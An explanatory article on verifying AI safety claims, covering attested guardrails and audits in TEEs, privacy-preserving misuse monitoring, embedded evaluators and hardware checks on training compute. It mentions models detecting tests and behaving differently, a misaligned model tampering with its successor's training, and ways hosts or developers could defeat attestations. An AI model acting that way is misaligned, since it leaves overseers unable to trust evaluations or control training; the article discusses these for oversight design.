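A guardrail is a program that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. Customers normally have to trust the developer's claim that one is in use. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to show that a guardrail ran, using a TEE. The developer runs its AI agent and an open-source guardrail together inside the TEE, and the hardware signs an attestation that the guardrail's code ran before the response went out. Users can check the attestation while the developer's agent stays private. The researchers built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

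Developers could deceive people about safety with an attestation that a guardrail ran and approved a response. A malicious developer controls the agent and can read the guardrail's code, so it can look for ways to make the guardrail approve harmful output. The attestation would still be accurate, because the guardrail did run and approve the response. An honest developer's guardrail can also miss harmful output, and a signature on its code doesn't show how often.

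The proof is therefore most useful against a developer who advertises a guardrail and then switches it off to save time or money, and much less useful against one who wants the harmful output to get through.

### Attestable Audits

Checking a test score involves more parties, and they may not trust one another. The provider wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret too, because a provider that knew them could train its model to pass. The test may also run on a cloud company's machine, which neither of them controls. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the provider send its weights and the auditor its questions, both encrypted, to a TEE that runs the test.

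The protocol has three steps:

1. In an optional preparation step, a TEE receives the provider's full model and quantizes it. It then publishes a signed statement that the smaller model, with one hash, came from the larger model, with another.
2. For the audit, the auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. A fresh TEE starts from a public software image, generates a key pair, and attests to both the image and the public key. The provider and the auditor check this attestation before they encrypt the model and the test to the key. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox (an isolated compartment) and releases a single overall result. It also publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and this goes into a transparency log.
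3. When people later use the model, another TEE fetches the audit record from the log and loads the provider's weights only if their hash matches. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

If the answer turns out to be harmful, the user can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it. The provider couldn't then claim that the answer came from a different version.

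#### The prototype and its costs

The researchers, from the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE. These enclaves have no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers used a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary CPU and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

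| | CPU with enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct general knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that an audit costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. Their prices support the first figure, but the second compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At the measured speeds and prices, a test that needed a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

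Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. It cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. The researchers expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later benchmarks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips suggest it could be far lower for a model that fits in one server, though those tests did not include this protocol.

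The preparation step saves memory, but the tested model isn't quite the one the provider may want to sell. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the general knowledge questions, a gap the researchers attribute to numerical precision and the amount of text the model could process at once. The toxicity rates differed by about one prompt in 500. A sample that small can't show whether quantization changes rarer and more dangerous behaviour.

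#### Whom the parties still trust

With Nitro, everyone has to trust Amazon, which both supplies the TEE and runs the machines. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one TEE would expose the weights or the questions.

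The attacks on Intel's and AMD's chips also matter for safety audits, because someone with a stolen attestation key could sign an excellent score for a test that never ran. An audit result may need to stay credible for years, whereas a customer's prompt is at risk mainly while a machine is processing it.

### Why an unsafe model can have a genuine score

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use their method after an accident to prove in court that the car was running an audited model. This would rule out some explanations for the accident, such as an untested update, but the audited model could still have been at fault.

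A signed result is only as informative as the test that produced it. One of the prototype's benchmarks asks questions on subjects such as history and law, and a perfect score on it would not show whether a model helps people make weapons. The questions stay secret to prevent cheating, so the public also has to trust that the auditor and the regulator chose good ones.

Even a good test samples only a few of the requests a model will get. The rule for unused canaries also applies here. If a model fails none of 500 independent test prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million requests. People who want harmful answers also look for the prompts most likely to produce them, so the model may fail much more often for them than it did in the test.

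The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main weaknesses of testing a finished model. Keeping the questions secret stops the provider from training on them, but the model may still detect that they are test questions. The attestation would then accurately record good behaviour that doesn't continue after release.

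Matching weight hashes also don't show that the test and the live service used the same system prompt, filters and tools.

Attested results can also be misleading if unfavourable ones go missing. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks, in which someone blocks a system's communications. The company that hosts a TEE usually controls its network connection, so it could stop a bad result from reaching the log, rerun the test and let a better result through.

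An attested audit is still useful. It prevents a company from inventing a score or secretly testing one model and selling another, and it catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. The tests of resellers showed that these problems are real, but preventing them does not show that the model is safe.

### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

Since testing can't find every problem before release, companies also promise to monitor how people use their models. This monitoring is where safety and privacy conflict most directly. An automatic filter that checks each request separately and keeps no records might not notice an attacker who rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

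Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says roughly that a system can't detect behaviour across time unless it remembers something (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Somebody therefore has to keep the prompts, or at least a record derived from them.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company has a 30-day retention rule because some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to notice without comparing an account's behaviour over time. In such cases the monitoring protects the customer too. But many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention.

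OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, both from 2026, are meant to resolve this by letting customers hold the record while automated systems search it.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | With the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, if the customer chooses this |
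| What automated systems do | Look for patterns across related interactions | Analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials |
| Who sees flagged content | The customer, and OpenAI's staff if the customer shares it | The customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic's staff required |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of the alert | No separate alert described |
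| Main exception | Staff review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are each optional |

#### Who can act on an alert

The systems differ most in what happens after an alert. OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the customer, while Anthropic leaves the response to the customer's own staff.

Sending the flag to the customer makes sense if a bank's employee is misusing the model or a thief has the bank's credentials. The bank wants to stop them, and it may have staff with permission to read material that outsiders can't legally see. But if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, the flag goes to the suspect. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it would learn of such a case under fully automated review.

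OpenAI can act in that case, but it has little information. A security company that tests its clients' networks may trigger the same category of alert as a criminal. According to OpenAI, customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and share material if they want to appeal. A customer with a wrongly restricted account may therefore have to choose between its privacy and its access to the model. In Gogia's view, zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

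Tetali also lists appeals as an unsolved problem with such designs. Investigators normally want more data after something goes wrong, but the privacy guarantee prevents them from getting it.

#### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's customers can keep the monitoring data under their own access policies and audit logs, which should help them see when a person or program reads the stored copy. But the model also had to process the prompt to answer it, and the customer's storage logs can't show whether Anthropic's servers kept a second copy. The same problem applies when customers hold the data for OpenAI's system.

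Confirming that the monitoring works is just as difficult. A customer who gets no alerts can't tell whether there was no misuse, the detector missed it, or the detector wasn't running. The public can see even less. In their announcements, neither company offers an attestation of the monitoring software or says that outsiders can read its code.

Miller links to a white paper that OpenAI has since published on Private Safety Processing. Such a paper can help experts judge a design, but customers would still need evidence that the live system follows it. Attestation could supply part of that evidence. Tetali argues that attestation and confidential computing can support safety checks without routine human access.

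If a company publishes the code of its misuse detector, outsiders can confirm what the detector does with prompts, but people who want to misuse the model can also study the code. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and says the hard part is verifying it.

Private Safety Processing is also limited to business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that the feature changes nothing for people on consumer ChatGPT plans, who never had zero data retention.

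### Evaluators inside the company

To verify a commitment that covers a whole company, somebody has to inspect the company from the inside. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators have often arrived too late, when a model was nearly ready for release. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model could try to tamper with the training of its successor. The risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alert. A test of the finished model doesn't check those procedures or what happened during internal use, even if the test is carefully attested.

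In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, covering training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

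In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessments are small so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. They will look for this behaviour in evaluations and internal use, and investigate whether training encourages it and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

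OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a favourable report means little to readers who don't know which systems the evaluators couldn't see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give them employee-level access. Apollo's announcement seems to support him, since it refers to "scoped rules of access".

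Embedded evaluators can follow up on a surprising answer or a server missing from a list, which an attestation can't do. They can also check whether staff follow the procedures in a safety policy. But outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and a team of six can't watch a whole company or rule out an undeclared model in a data centre that nobody has told them about.

### Checking training and total computing use

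Proposals to limit AI training usually start from the fact that the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a run needs *C* operations and each chip performs *s* useful operations per second for *t* seconds, the number of chips needed is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *t*)

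An NVIDIA H100 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take almost eight years. Tens of thousands of these chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. Software, by contrast, is easy to copy and hide. This is the main reason to think inspectors could enforce rules on training through hardware.

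#### Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit worked out an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips without inspectors knowing.

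The second part builds on proof of learning. A developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, and a checker repeats some of the steps between them to see whether they produce the same versions. Rounding makes an exact match difficult, as it does when a checker repeats a model's answers.

Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. Suppose a company uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot. If inspectors choose 300 declared chips at random, the chance that they find at least one such snapshot is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As in an ordinary audit, though, the sample can only include chips the company has declared.

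Shavit wanted to leave consumer devices alone and keep companies' models, data and training methods confidential. His paper proposed a design, and ordinary chips still lack the features it needs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-evident log of its use, and that someone who controls the host can reset or forge its activity counters.

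#### Several independent checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study whose methods include rerunning part of past workloads, examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

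The study includes separate devices because a country may not trust chips that its rival designed or has held for years. It calls for enough overlap between checks that a cheater would have to defeat several at once, which is a more realistic basis for trust than a single perfect chip. But the study acknowledges that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies it describes.

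#### Measuring a GPU through puzzles

Monfared and colleagues examine what an inspector could learn without trusting the GPU, its firmware or the computer it sits in. They propose sending the GPU puzzles and timing its responses, which should take longer if the GPU is busy with other work.

They study four kinds of measurement:

- Puzzles that the GPU can split among thousands of threads measure how much parallel work it can do.
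- Chains of calculations, in which each step needs the result of the one before, show whether it worked without interruption.
- Large matrix multiplications test the specialised circuits that do most of the work in AI models.
- A memory test uses the speed of access to tell whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere else.

In one puzzle, the GPU must find an input *x* whose hash *H*(*x*) is below a target. It can only do this by trying many inputs, while the inspector can check the answer with a single hash. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the inspector can set the amount of work by choosing the target. Each puzzle contains a new random number and a timestamp, so the GPU's owner cannot prepare answers in advance.

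The inspector averages the reply times over a number of rounds and compares the result with a limit, 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. If *λ* is 0.5, the limit is two seconds, so an average of 1.6 seconds is acceptable. An average of 2.5 seconds suggests that the GPU was slow, absent or busy with other work.

An inspector could learn something from this about how busy a GPU is, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The researchers describe their measurements as heuristic signs of use, not proofs, and they don't propose a way to enforce rules with them. Some of the puzzles also use a lot of power and generate heat. The matrix version is more efficient, but the owner still can't use the time spent on puzzles for paid work.

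#### Objections

All of these methods work poorly on undeclared hardware. An inspector can't send puzzles to a GPU or take snapshots from it without knowing it exists. Tracking new chips from the factory would help over time, but it would miss chips sold before tracking began. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the problem is less serious for the biggest training runs than for smaller ones or for using a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training it.

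The security problem is worse here than when a customer wants to protect a prompt. Intel and AMD expect a server's operator to keep physical attackers away, but in this case the operator is the party under inspection. Researchers have broken TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000, and the operator may be a government with far more money and years to work on the chips. Monfared and colleagues avoided relying on TEEs partly because past attacks on them have succeeded.

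Companies and governments also have reasons to keep inspectors out. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the data and some version of the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Published designs are meant to keep the checking confidential, but inspectors then have to trust the equipment that does it. Storing prompts for inspection also conflicts with zero data retention.

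Some critics worry more about the inspectors. Equipment that lets a government count training runs could also let it watch how companies and citizens use AI, or control who may use large amounts of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that its methods need safeguards against abuse and concentration of power. Limiting the rules to large clusters, as Shavit suggested, would reduce the intrusion but leave small operators unmonitored.

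The cost is hard to estimate because so much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Chipmakers would have to redesign their products, developers would have to store records, and inspectors would need their own trusted computers to repeat calculations. These costs might be tolerable for a run that uses tens of thousands of chips, but they would be much harder to justify for a university with a few dozen GPUs.

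A limit on computation is also only a rough limit on danger. With better training methods, developers can produce the same abilities using fewer operations, and a small amount of extra training can make an existing model more dangerous. An inspector might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit and still know very little about what the finished model can do.
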